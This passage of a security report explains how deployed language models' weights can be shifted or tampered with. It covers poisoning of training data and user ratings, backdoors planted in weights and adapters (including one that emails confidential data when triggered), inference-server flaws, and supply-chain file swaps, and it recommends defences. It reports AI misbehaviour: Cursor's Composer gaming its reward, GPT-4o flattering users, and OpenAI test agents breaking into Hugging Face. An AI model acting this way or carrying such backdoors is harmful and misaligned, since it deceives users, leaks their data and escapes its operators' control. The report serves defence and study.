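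Jackson and colleagues also report two cases of reward hacking, in which training raises the reward without improving the work. Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Invalid calls therefore never earned a negative reward, and Composer began making them on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking a clarifying question instead. Composer asked more questions and edited less, and its editing rate would have kept falling steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

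Both faults came from Cursor's own rules for scoring user data rather than from an outsider, but an outsider who knew of such a quirk could try to exploit it. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to sustain than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done object when the model stops being useful. That is true of faults that annoy users, but a security hole doesn't annoy them if the code otherwise runs well, so they may accept and reward the edit.

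### Which chats the large providers train on

General chat models change more slowly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year after its May 2024 launch, roughly one every ten weeks. Each update combined several separately tested changes to training, and the resulting checkpoint then went through automated tests, staff trials and a small A/B test.

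The provider's terms determine whether a chat can be used for training. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok train on consumer conversations unless the user opts out, according to Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (September 2026). Meta gives its US users no way to opt out.

Anthropic began training on users' chats only in 2025. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents the change as a choice for users of its Free, Pro and Max plans. In November 2026, UA.News' *Google introduces separate chat history and AI training settings*, relaying an Ars Technica report, described Google's introduction of separate switches for chat history and training, with training still on by default. Gemini users had previously needed to turn off their chat history to keep their chats out of training.

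The table also draws on OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Business Today's *Can people at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft read your AI chats?*.

| Provider | Ordinary consumer chats | Chats on which the user gives feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | May go into training unless the user opts out; Temporary Chats do not | The whole conversation may go into training, even after an opt-out |
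| Anthropic | Go into training if the user's setting allows it; Incognito chats do not | Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to 5 years and may train on it |
| Google | May go into training unless the user turns the setting off | May go into training even with the setting off |

By contrast, OpenAI does not train on data from its business products or API unless the customer opts in. Anthropic has the same default for its commercial products, with an exception for feedback. Staff questions to the HR assistant about parental leave therefore don't affect OpenAI's next model unless the company chooses to share the data.

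These terms address privacy but do little to prevent manipulation. Anthropic, for example, removes the link between a rating and the user's identity before using the rating. This protects the user's privacy, but it could make it harder to notice that hundreds of ratings came from one person, unless Anthropic checks for this beforehand.

Opting out also does not undo earlier training. It applies to future chats, and Google does not remove chats that reviewers have already read and added to the training data. Even if a provider deleted every stored copy of a conversation, any effect on the weights would remain.

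### How ordinary ratings can make a model worse

Ratings can steer a model badly even when no attacker is involved. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) measured this effect in a live product. They used the "Love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. About one reply in a thousand gets one. They collected a million replies, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a model to predict whether a reply would earn a heart. They then trained a Llama model with 70 billion weights, using these predictions as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (0.3).

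The researchers tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users. Users gave 9.7% more hearts when the heart reward had a weight of 0.1 than when there was no such reward, and 28% more when the weight was 0.3. The chatbot's tone became more bubbly, and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell somewhat. When the researchers optimized too hard for hearts, the model began ending its replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because users often leave a heart as they close a conversation.

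The heart reward also penalized proper refusals, because users rarely give them hearts. Han and colleagues tried filtering such examples out of the data, but this helped only slightly. They left most of the data unchanged, including adversarial examples, and relied on the separate safety reward to counter them. The main protection in this pipeline therefore applied during the weight update, and an attacker's hearts would have entered the training data along with everyone else's.

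An update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished rolling out on April 25, 2025, made ChatGPT markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also believes the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

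The checkpoint had passed evaluation. It did well on the automated tests, and users who tried it in the A/B test seemed to like it, but none of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it based on the test results. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped cause the problem.

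OpenAI edited the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which it could do because the earlier checkpoint still existed. The rollback took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since said that it will treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when the A/B results are good.

It is uncertain how much of the change the ratings caused. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with the same update without the ratings. Meta's experiment is better evidence of the effect of user feedback because its versions differed only in the weight on the heart reward.

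### Planting something on purpose

An attacker who wants a specific effect can write documents and hope that a developer trains on them. Researchers once assumed that this would get harder as models grew. If an attacker needed to control 0.1% of the training data, poisoning a model trained on 260 billion tokens would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 such documents were enough. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Half of the models got about 20 tokens of training text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and the rest got half or double that.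 The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random positions. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains the trigger. Here, the behaviour was writing gibberish after the trigger.

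The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text had visibly broken down. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

In later stages of training, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. The same was true of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the team fine-tuned through OpenAI's API.

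The training in the main experiment was realistic for its size, but a production pipeline has further steps that could defeat the attack. After learning from raw text, a commercial model is trained extensively to be helpful and safe. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted at the start would survive this later training, and they describe earlier findings as inconclusive. In a separate test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. Gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach, and pages of random tokens should be easy to filter out. A model with 13 billion weights is much smaller than Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion. The result removes one reason to think large models are safe, which was that their data would dilute the poison, but Souly and colleagues say they have not shown a complete attack.

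Ratings give an attacker less control, because the model writes the text. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this limit. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and give one of two answers depending on the result. For an invented animal called a wag, the false answer says it lives in the African jungle, and the true answer says no such species is recognised. The attacker gives the false answer a thumbs-up and the true answer a thumbs-down. The attacker needs the coin flip because there would be nothing to reward if the model never gave the false answer, and ratings could teach it little if it always did.

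The researchers trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 2,000 rated examples, 200 of them from the attacker. When they then asked about wags without mentioning coins, the model picked the false answer to multiple-choice questions 51% of the time, up from 5%. The rate was 65% when the attacker had added the question "What is a Wag?" to the coin prompt. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%.

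The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With 200 poisoned examples, the model reverted to its pre-attack answers about wags and the financial news. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, only 16% of open answers contained the false content. The exception was insecure code. After 200 examples that favoured switching off a security check on web connections, 60% of the model's solutions to open-ended tasks switched it off. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to overturn what it has learned.

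A revised version of the paper, which the machine-learning conference ICLR listed in 2026 as *LLM Hypnosis*, builds on the 250-document study and also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. A hundred poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones still produced the false financial news in 73% of multiple-choice answers. The attack's success depends on the training method, however. With another common method, the figures for wags were only 11% in multiple-choice answers and 5% in open answers. The paper calls the two methods' results comparable, which overstates their similarity.

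The first half of this attack works on a frontier model. GPT-5 followed the coin instruction and produced the false answer 43% of the time, so an attacker would have had false answers to reward. Nobody has shown the second half on a commercial service. The researchers assembled the training data themselves, without account limits, filters or a competing safety reward. They also did not test a rapid cycle like Cursor's, in which each batch comes from a new checkpoint and the operator discards old data. On a commercial service, hundreds of coin-flip prompts about one animal would be conspicuous in the provider's logs.

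### Test-time training

In all these cases, the weights stay fixed while a model answers and change only with the next checkpoint. Test-time training works differently. The model has a large set of fixed weights W and a small set of adjustable weights S, and while it reads an input x, the program updates the small set:

S' = S − η∇ℓ(x; S)

The program takes a gradient step and uses the result, S', for what follows. The target for this step comes from the input itself. For example, the model may predict each next word of a document it is reading, and the loss ℓ measures how wrong those predictions are. Some designs build this step into the model's layers. Others train a temporary LoRA adapter on a problem's worked examples before the model attempts the answer.

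Users of such a system change its weights by sending text. If every session starts from the same saved values and the server discards the updated weights S' at the end, a user affects only that session, much as earlier messages do in an ordinary chat. If the server carried S' over to other people's sessions, or the operator merged it into W, one user's text could alter the model for everyone without passing through any filter or evaluation.

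If S were the size of the 0.55 GB adapter worked out earlier, keeping separate weights for each of a thousand simultaneous sessions would take 550 GB of memory, before counting gradients.

It is unclear whether any large deployed service uses test-time training. OpenAI's account of its ChatGPT updates and Cursor's accounts of Tab and Composer describe training that ends in a new checkpoint, and none mentions weights that change within a session. These companies or others could still use the technique without announcing it. Cursor's "real-time" training differs from test-time training because all users of a checkpoint share the same weights, and a programmer's reactions can affect the weights only in a later release, which may arrive the same afternoon.

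## Server functions and software flaws that let weights be overwritten

The model-serving programs vLLM and SGLang include functions that overwrite a running model's weights on instructions from the network. They are there because reinforcement learning can produce new weights after every training step, and the server that generates the model's practice answers needs them promptly. An outsider who can reach one of these functions may be able to replace the model. A flaw in the server's code can have the same result if it lets an outsider run a program on the server.

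### Why an inference server can overwrite its own weights

Reinforcement learning alternates between generating text and updating the model. Inference servers generate text quickly, so training teams often run one alongside the trainer, on separate accelerators. After an update, the trainer has new weights while the server still has the old ones. Hao, Hegde and colleagues (2026) explain in *Native RL APIs in vLLM* that the server's weights need regular updates so that its answers come from a recent version of the model.

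Restarting the server with a new checkpoint each time would work but be slow. A model the size of Kimi K2.5 takes about 2.1 TB at 16 bits per weight. *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM* (Hao, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to split the transfer for models this large, so that each accelerator fetches only its own slice. Training frameworks used to add their own code to vLLM for receiving weights, but vLLM now has standard functions for it.

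In vLLM, the trainer first calls /init_weight_transfer_engine, which opens a channel between the trainer and the server's accelerators. It does this once, before training begins. Each cycle then goes as follows:

1. The server generates answers to a batch of problems with the current weights W.
2. A grader scores the answers. The trainer uses the scores to take a gradient step and now holds W'.
3. The trainer calls /pause, and the server stops generating. Depending on the setting, it abandons unfinished answers, completes them first, or freezes them halfway.
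4. The trainer calls /start_weight_update and then /update_weights, once or several times. These calls carry only a description of what is coming, such as the names and shapes of the weight matrices. The numbers themselves travel over the faster channel, and the server writes them over the old ones.
5. The trainer calls /finish_weight_update, and the server does any final processing, such as converting the weights to a more compact number format.
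6. The trainer calls /resume. The server usually discards the keys and values it had cached, because it computed them from W, and carries on with W'.

If the server froze an answer halfway, that answer begins under W and ends under W'.

An example from vLLM completely replaces a small model's weights. The server starts with dummy weights and answers a prompt with nonsense. A script then sends the real weights over the network, and the server produces normal text without restarting. Hao and colleagues report that a team called Prime-RL used the same functions at scale with GLM-5.1, a large open-weight model, on 128 accelerators for generation and another 128 for training. They report that the system ran stably for more than 100 training steps.

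Nothing in this cycle checks whether the new weights are better or worse than the old ones. According to vLLM's *Weight Transfer*, any program that follows the published protocol can act as the trainer, even if it doesn't run vLLM's software. One transfer method sends a patch for only some of the weights. The model's integrity therefore depends on who can reach these functions.

### What vLLM's API key leaves open

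Suppose the company with the HR assistant stops paying for OpenAI's API and runs an open-weight model on its own server with vLLM. It sets an API key so that only the assistant can use the server. The key covers only addresses that begin with /v1, /v2, /inference or /cohere, though an administrator might expect it to cover every function.

The weight-transfer functions have addresses outside these groups. vLLM's *Security* lists /update_weights and /init_weight_transfer_engine among the endpoints that need no key even when the operator has set one, and warns that an attacker who can reach the server could use them to update the model's weights.

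This warning is too strong for a server with default settings. According to vLLM's weight-transfer documentation, these endpoints work only if the operator has turned on development mode by setting VLLM_SERVER_DEV_MODE=1. The source code of version 0.16.0 confirms this. The server checks the setting when it starts and, if development mode is off, never registers the endpoints, so a request to /update_weights fails. The two pages still disagreed in late 2026, when the security page listed /update_weights separately from the endpoints it marked as available only in development mode. For versions after 0.16.0, the weight-transfer documentation is probably more reliable than the security page's general list.

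Even with development mode on, a server probably needs a second setting before it will accept new weights. vLLM's worked example starts the server with both development mode and a weight-transfer configuration, which names the transfer method. In version 0.16.0, the code behind /update_weights passes the request to the engine, the part of the server that runs the model, without checking for this configuration. vLLM's documentation does not describe what the engine does if the configuration is missing. An error is most likely, but an operator should not rely on it.

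Turning on vLLM's development mode just to update weights during training also opens other functions. The most powerful is /collective_rpc, which is available only in this mode and lets the caller run any of the engine's internal methods. The vLLM project calls it "extremely dangerous". The API key protects neither this function nor the weight-update function.

| Function in vLLM | What a caller can change | What the operator must turn on | Protection by the API key |
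| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| /update_weights and related functions | Some or all of the weights | Development mode and, it seems, a weight-transfer configuration | None |
| /collective_rpc | Anything the engine's methods can change | Development mode | None |
| /v1/load_lora_adapter | The adapters available on the server | Adapter support and runtime loading | Yes |
| gRPC Control service | The weights, if the operator has configured transfer; it can also pause or stop the engine | A separate gRPC port | None |

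Loading LoRA adapters at runtime is off by default, and turning it on takes two settings. The key protects this function, but the HR assistant uses the same key for ordinary questions, so anyone who obtained it from the assistant's code could also load an adapter. The vLLM project advises operators to restrict the function to trusted administrators by other means, such as a proxy.

vLLM's gRPC interface, a second way for programs to communicate with the server, offered only text generation in version 0.26.0. Newer versions add a Control service that can start weight updates on a server configured for them. The interface has no login or encryption, and vLLM's developers intend it only for trusted programs on a private network. It is off unless the operator gives it a port. An administrator who enabled it for text generation should check what else it offers after an upgrade.

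### How loading a file can run code

The functions in the table do what their developers intended. Other ways to reach the weights depend on mistakes in the server's code. Many of those mistakes involve pickle, a format Python programs use to save objects or send them to each other. Converting the bytes back into an object is called deserialisation, or unpickling when the format is pickle.

A pickle file can describe almost any Python object, and some objects need complicated steps to rebuild, so the format stores instructions along with the data. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, explains that the program executes these instructions while loading the file. Whoever made the file chose the instructions, which might build a table of numbers but might also delete a folder or contact another machine. Checking afterwards whether the result is a model is too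 late, because the instructions have already run.

Model weights don't need any of this flexibility. They are tensors, or arrays of numbers, and a file can describe each tensor with a name, a number format and a shape, followed by the numbers. For example, an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix at 16 bits per number takes up 134,217,728 bytes. A program can check that the file contains that many bytes for the matrix and copy them into memory. Safetensors, the format of many published open models, works this way. The program that reads it could still have a bug, but the format has no place for instructions.

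This protects the server from the file but doesn't protect the model from bad weights, because a matrix that makes the model give harmful answers is still a valid list of numbers.

Some software still uses pickle but limits which functions a pickle can call. A denylist blocks specific functions, so it fails if the developer overlooks a dangerous one. An allowlist is safer because it permits only the few functions needed to rebuild tensors. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, provides an allowlist through its weights_only setting.

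### The SGLang flaws of July 2026

Both kinds of restriction failed in SGLang. On July 30, 2026, CERT/CC published note VU#281278 on six flaws in SGLang, which researcher Apoorv Dayal had reported. An attacker can exploit most of them without logging in. The table groups the flaws by what they let an attacker do and lists their CVE numbers, the standard public identifiers for software flaws.

| What an attacker can do | Flaw | Where it is |
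| --- | --- | --- |
| Run code | CVE-2026-15969 | A function that loads an adapter sent in the request |
| Run code | CVE-2026-15976 | /update_weights_from_disk, which loads new weights from files |
| Run code | CVE-2026-15971 | The optional dumper subsystem, if the operator has enabled it and given it a port |
| Copy the weights | CVE-2026-15978 | Two functions for sending weights to other machines, if the operator has set no API key |
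| Read files and reach internal services | CVE-2026-15974 | The handling of image addresses in chat requests |
| Read credentials | CVE-2026-15977 | A function that reports server information, if the operator has set only an administrator key |

Three of the six flaws are in functions that move weights or adapters. The adapter function used a denylist that missed some dangerous calls. The function that loads weights from disk could fall back to reading a file with `weights_only` turned off, which would let a malicious file run code. The flaw that exposes the weights does not change them.

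CERT/CC warns that attackers could run code on the server, copy the weights or overwrite files. It does not mention altered weights, but it is fairly safe to infer that attackers could alter them, because code running with the server's permissions can probably write to the memory that holds them. A restart would undo a change made only in memory. To make the change last, the attacker would also need permission to write to the checkpoint file.

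The function that loads weights from disk is designed to replace the running model with another checkpoint. Fixing the unpickling flaw would stop an outsider who can call this function from running code, but they might still be able to swap the model. CERT/CC does not discuss this simpler problem.

CERT/CC reported no fix when it published the note, and SGLang's maintainers had not responded to its attempts to coordinate. OSV's *CVE-2026-15976* (2026), a database entry for the flaw in /update_weights_from_disk, rates its severity 9.8 out of 10. The August 12 version of the entry lists no fixed release and gives 0.5.15 as the last affected one. Later releases may also be vulnerable, since 0.5.15 may have been the newest at the time. An operator would have to check a later release's code, or ask the maintainers, before relying on it.

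### Earlier flaws in SGLang

A similar function, /update_weights_from_tensor, accepts new weights as part of a request. GitLab's *CVE-2025-10164* (2025) describes a similar flaw in it, unsafe deserialisation. An outsider could exploit the flaw over the network, and a working exploit was public. The developers did not respond to the report, but the flaw affects only versions before 0.5.4, according to releasealert.dev's *CVE History*. A fix for the July 2026 flaws could likewise appear without a reply to CERT/CC.

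In March 2026, the cloud-security company Orca Security published three more deserialisation flaws in SGLang. Two let an outsider run code without logging in if the operator had exposed the image and video features, or a feature that splits work between machines. The third was in a script for replaying crash records, and an attacker could exploit it only by getting someone to run the script on a malicious file. Version 0.5.10 fixed at least the flaws in the work-splitting feature and the script.

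Researchers at Antiproof reported three more flaws the same month and published them in May. Two let an attacker run code. The third, CVE-2026-7302, lets an outsider save an uploaded file anywhere on the machine where the server can write. Antiproof does not mention weights, but if the server can write to the checkpoint folder, an outsider could replace the model's files without running any code.

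Antiproof also found that SGLang's safe defaults did not help operators who followed its instructions. One flaw is harmless unless the server accepts connections from other machines, which it does not do by default, but every serving example in SGLang's installation guide allows them. Another flaw requires an option that is off by default, but SGLang's documentation recommends enabling it to serve two popular models, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.

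According to CERT/CC's official notice, *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026), attackers can exploit the three flaws only if image and video generation is on. Antiproof, which found the flaws, lists no such condition for the one that depends on the recommended option. An operator of a text-only model who read only the CERT/CC notice could wrongly conclude that none of the three applied.

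Two weeks before the six flaws of July 30, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described another flaw, in an optional backup feature for large models. Together these notices cover 14 flaws in less than a year, nine of which involve unsafe deserialisation. The maintainers have begun replacing pickle with msgpack, a format for plain data. But at the end of July, SGLang still used pickle by default for messages between its processes, and CERT/CC recommended that operators turn this off.

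### Whether anyone has changed a production model this way

No attacker has been publicly confirmed to have altered a production language model's weights through an inference server, and none of these advisories reports such a case. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-15976* (2026), another database entry for the flaw in /update_weights_from_disk, lists its exploitation status as "poc" (proof of concept), meaning that demonstration code existed but nobody had reported a real attack. That rating dates from the day after the flaw became public, so it does not reflect anything that happened later.

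An attack could also go unnoticed. An operator might look at a vLLM server's health check and the version label for its weights, but neither is a reliable check on the weights themselves. Load balancers use the health check to decide whether a server can take requests, but according to vLLM, it can still pass after a failed weight update has left the model partly reloaded. A trainer can change the version label without changing the weights, and updating the label at the end of a transfer is optional, so new weights can carry an old label.

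### Keeping outsiders away from these functions

The HR assistant needs only one function on the company's vLLM server, /v1/chat/completions. In front of the server, the company can put a reverse proxy, a program that receives every request, passes on those to that address, and rejects the rest. vLLM's documentation calls this the most effective approach. The allowlist also blocks functions that a later version adds to the same web server, even if the administrator doesn't know about them.

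This rule would block outside requests to the vulnerable SGLang functions in four of the six flaws of July 2026: the two that load weights or adapters, the one that sends weights out, and the one that leaks credentials. It would not stop the image flaw, which is in the chat function, because that function has to stay open. The company could block requests that contain images, since an assistant that answers questions about parental leave doesn't need them. The separate remedy for the dumper flaw is to leave the dumper off.

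A proxy does not protect a server that people can reach directly. Large models run on several machines, which constantly exchange data. vLLM handles this exchange with PyTorch's communication software, which has no access control, sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections from anywhere. The vLLM project therefore advises operators to put these machines on an isolated network, with a firewall that blocks incoming connections to everything except the main API port. The same applies to Ray, a system that can spread vLLM across machines. According to the vLLM project, anyone who can connect to a Ray cluster can run code on all of its machines.

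NVIDIA's Dynamo, which coordinates groups of inference servers, puts the weight-update functions on an administrative server attached to each worker, separate from the public interface. A firewall can therefore block outsiders from these servers while users continue to reach the model.

Isolation can fail if the model has tools that run inside the network. vLLM's optional demonstration tools include one that runs Python code written by the model. The code runs in a restricted environment called a container, which by default may be able to reach other machines on the internal network. A user could then get the model to write code that attacks internal services with no login. This gives someone who can only send text a possible route to the server's internals, though it requires an unsafe combination of settings. The container should have no access to the internal network.

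An operator can limit the damage from a successful attack by making the checkpoint folder read-only for the server. The server only has to read its weights at startup, so this causes little disruption. It would stop an attacker from using a flaw like CVE-2026-7302 to replace the files, unless the server runs with administrator rights, which could let the attacker lift the restriction. A read-only folder does not protect the copy of the weights in memory. vLLM also needs a writable cache folder for compiled code and other files, and it loads some of them without checking their integrity. An attacker who altered these files might get code to run at the next start, even if the checkpoint was intact. After an intrusion, the operator should clear the cache as well as restart the server.

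The operator can also remove the weight-update functions from the software. vLLM's default settings only leave the addresses unregistered, so the code is still installed, and a configuration copied from a training server could turn it on. A build without the code prevents this mistake, but it would not stop an attacker who can already run programs on the server, since they could bring their own code. The operator would also have to maintain its own version of the software and add each security fix to it, which is a lot of work for software that still needs as many fixes as SGLang.

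Most operators will find it easier to use separate servers for training and for the public. Development mode can then be on only in the training servers, inside a closed network. To release a new checkpoint, the operator starts new public servers with it and shuts down the old ones. The public servers then don't need a function that overwrites their weights while they run, but they will still load whatever is in the checkpoint file.

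## Swapped or altered weight files, and the hashes and signatures that detect them

A server's weight files have usually passed through several organisations' systems, and an outsider who replaces a file along the way can change the model without access to the server. Suppose the company with the HR assistant wants to run an open-weight model with 7 billion weights. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up about 14 GB. The publisher splits it into several files, called shards, and uploads them to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The company downloads the shards, perhaps compresses them, and stores the result in an internal registry, its library of approved models. The server loads its weights from the registry.

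| Stage | Who could replace or alter the file |
| --- | --- |
| Publisher's account on the hub | Someone with a stolen credential, or an intruder in the hub's own systems |
| Download by name | Someone who has taken over the publisher's old name or invented a similar one |
| Conversion or compression | Whoever runs the conversion, or someone who can impersonate that service |
| Internal registry | An intruder who can write to the storage, or someone who diverts the upload |
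| Server's disk | An intruder on the server |

### Who can write to a model's page

A publisher's software logs in to Hugging Face with a token, a secret string that works like a password. Anyone who holds a token with write permission can upload a new version of the model, and people who download the model by name then get that version.

Developers sometimes leave tokens in public code by mistake. In November 2023, researchers at the security company Lasso searched Hugging Face and GitHub and found 1,681 tokens that still worked, according to SecurityWeek. The tokens gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. Lasso counted 655 users whose tokens had write permission, 77 of them for organisations' repositories. Hugging Face has since dropped organisation-wide tokens and introduced fine-grained ones, which an owner can restrict to particular repositories.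 A thief can do less with a fine-grained token, but one used to publish a model must still allow changes to that model.

An intruder in the hub's own systems might not need a publisher's token. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing an internal cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing OpenAI's technical report, states that the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one machine, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

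The published findings on the Hugging Face intrusion do not include any altered model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications hosted on the site). According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company later found no unauthorised commit (a saved change to a repository), container image or package that had shipped through its software supply chain. Dubach cautions that this does not mean the agents lacked write access.

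The agents did leave material in public repositories. HiddenLayer, a security company, calls these repositories "dead drops", after the places where spies leave things for later collection. Storing files on the hub is different from changing weights that other people download. Anyone who had recorded a model's hashes before July could check whether the model had changed by downloading it again and comparing the hashes.

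### A familiar name with a new owner

Hugging Face identifies a model by its author and its name, as in AIOrg/Translator_v1. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, point out that after an author deletes its account, a stranger can register the same author name and upload a different model under the old model name. Software that downloads the model by name will then get the stranger's version.

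The switch is harder to notice if the publisher moved its models to a new account before deleting the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so customers' software keeps working and they have no reason to update it. Once a stranger registers the old name, the redirection stops and the same software downloads the stranger's model without interruption.

In an experiment, Saraf and Balassiano of Palo Alto Networks registered abandoned names that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still offered for deployment, then uploaded models containing code that connected back to their own machines. Both services ran the code, which the researchers later removed. They also found thousands of open-source projects that refer to names a stranger could claim. Google now scans for orphaned models every day and blocks their deployment to Vertex AI.

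The company with the HR assistant can avoid the problem by requesting a specific commit as well as a name. A commit's identifier is a hash that depends on the files' contents, so the new owner of a name cannot attach different files to the old identifier. The download fails if the original repository is gone, so the company should also keep its own copy.

Attackers can also invent a convincing name. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) reports that one such repository delivered malware to 244,000 users, though the figure may count downloads rather than people. The malware came through a loader script that accompanied the model and did not depend on the weights. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

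### Conversion, compression and the internal registry

Compressing a model usually means quantising it, which is storing each weight with fewer bits. At 4 bits per weight, the company's 14 GB model shrinks to about 3.5 GB. The compressed file has a different hash, so the company can't check it against the publisher's hash. If the company does the compression itself, it can check the original first and then record a hash of the result. If it downloads a copy that somebody else compressed, it has to trust that person.

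Hugging Face offered a bot that converted models to safetensors, a format that stores only numbers, and submitted the result to the model's repository. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a DeepLearning.AI article, researchers built a malicious model that let them impersonate this bot. An attacker could have used the same method to propose changes to any repository that trusted the bot and to replace users' models.

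Uploading a sound model to a registry can expose it to an attacker. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) describes a flaw in the software that customers use to upload models to Vertex AI. The software first copied the model to a cloud storage folder, called a bucket, whose name it built from the customer's project ID and region. Because bucket names are unique across Google Cloud, an attacker who worked out the name could claim it by creating the bucket before the customer did. The software checked that the bucket existed but not who owned it, so it uploaded the customer's model to the attacker's bucket.

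Google's service read the model about 2.5 seconds after the upload. Hadad's program reacted to a new file in about 0.8 seconds, which left enough time to swap it. In the demonstration, the replacement file ran code when the service loaded it, but an attacker could have swapped in altered weights the same way. The attack worked only if the customer had never used the default bucket in that region and had not chosen a different bucket. Google completed its fix in version 1.148.0 of the software, released in April 2026.

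### What researchers have hidden in weights

An attacker who can replace a weight file needs a replacement that still works well, or the victim will soon notice. Such a file is cheap to make. In one experiment, the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that when run in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line programming tool, the model handed over a project's credentials when the trigger appeared. In another experiment, the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear needed ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100 to make a model reliably write code with a serious security hole, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*.

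A backdoor can also sit in an adapter, which leaves the base model's files untouched. The security firm originsec built one for an imaginary drug company's assistant, and Red Hat reproduced the experiment in September 2026. The adapter has 8.8 million weights, which take up about 35 MB at four bytes each, and the base model has half a billion. Its training data consisted of 270 examples:

| Examples | What the user writes | What the model learns to do |
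| --- | --- | --- |
| 130 | A request containing confidential drug data | Email the data to an outside address, then answer normally |
| 55 | A general question about drugs | Answer |
| 45 | A request to email a colleague | Send the email to the colleague |
| 40 | Notes and small talk | Respond normally |

The 140 harmless examples teach the model to keep using email properly, since an assistant that refused to send ordinary messages would attract attention. Training took six and a half minutes on a gaming graphics card.

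Red Hat tried four prompts, two of which contained confidential material. The model sent out the data in both of those and behaved normally in the other two. This shows that the attack can work, but not how often. Red Hat invented the data and the addresses, and the email tool only wrote to a local file. A user would have seen an ordinary reply, but the email would have appeared among the model's tool calls, so an operator who restricted outgoing addresses could have blocked it.

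Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BadEngram*, changed far less of a much larger model. They worked on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 176 billion weights, 51 billion of them in a memory table. The model looks up entries in this table by short sequences of tokens and adds what it finds to its internal state. Leaving out a filtering step, the addition is

Δh = α W e

where e is the retrieved entry, W is a matrix that converts the entry into a change to the internal state, and the gate α is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the change gets through. (Qwen's version uses four gates.) The researchers left the table and the rest of the model alone. They retrained only the weights that convert the entries and set the gates, which number 32.8 million, or 0.019% of the model. The trigger was the string "ZQV-7192".

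They trained separate altered copies for two standard collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench, and tested each copy on requests it had not seen in training (115 from HarmBench and 50 from AdvBench). The table shows the share of requests for which the model produced actually harmful content.

| Model and prompt | HarmBench | AdvBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
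| Original, with trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered, with trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

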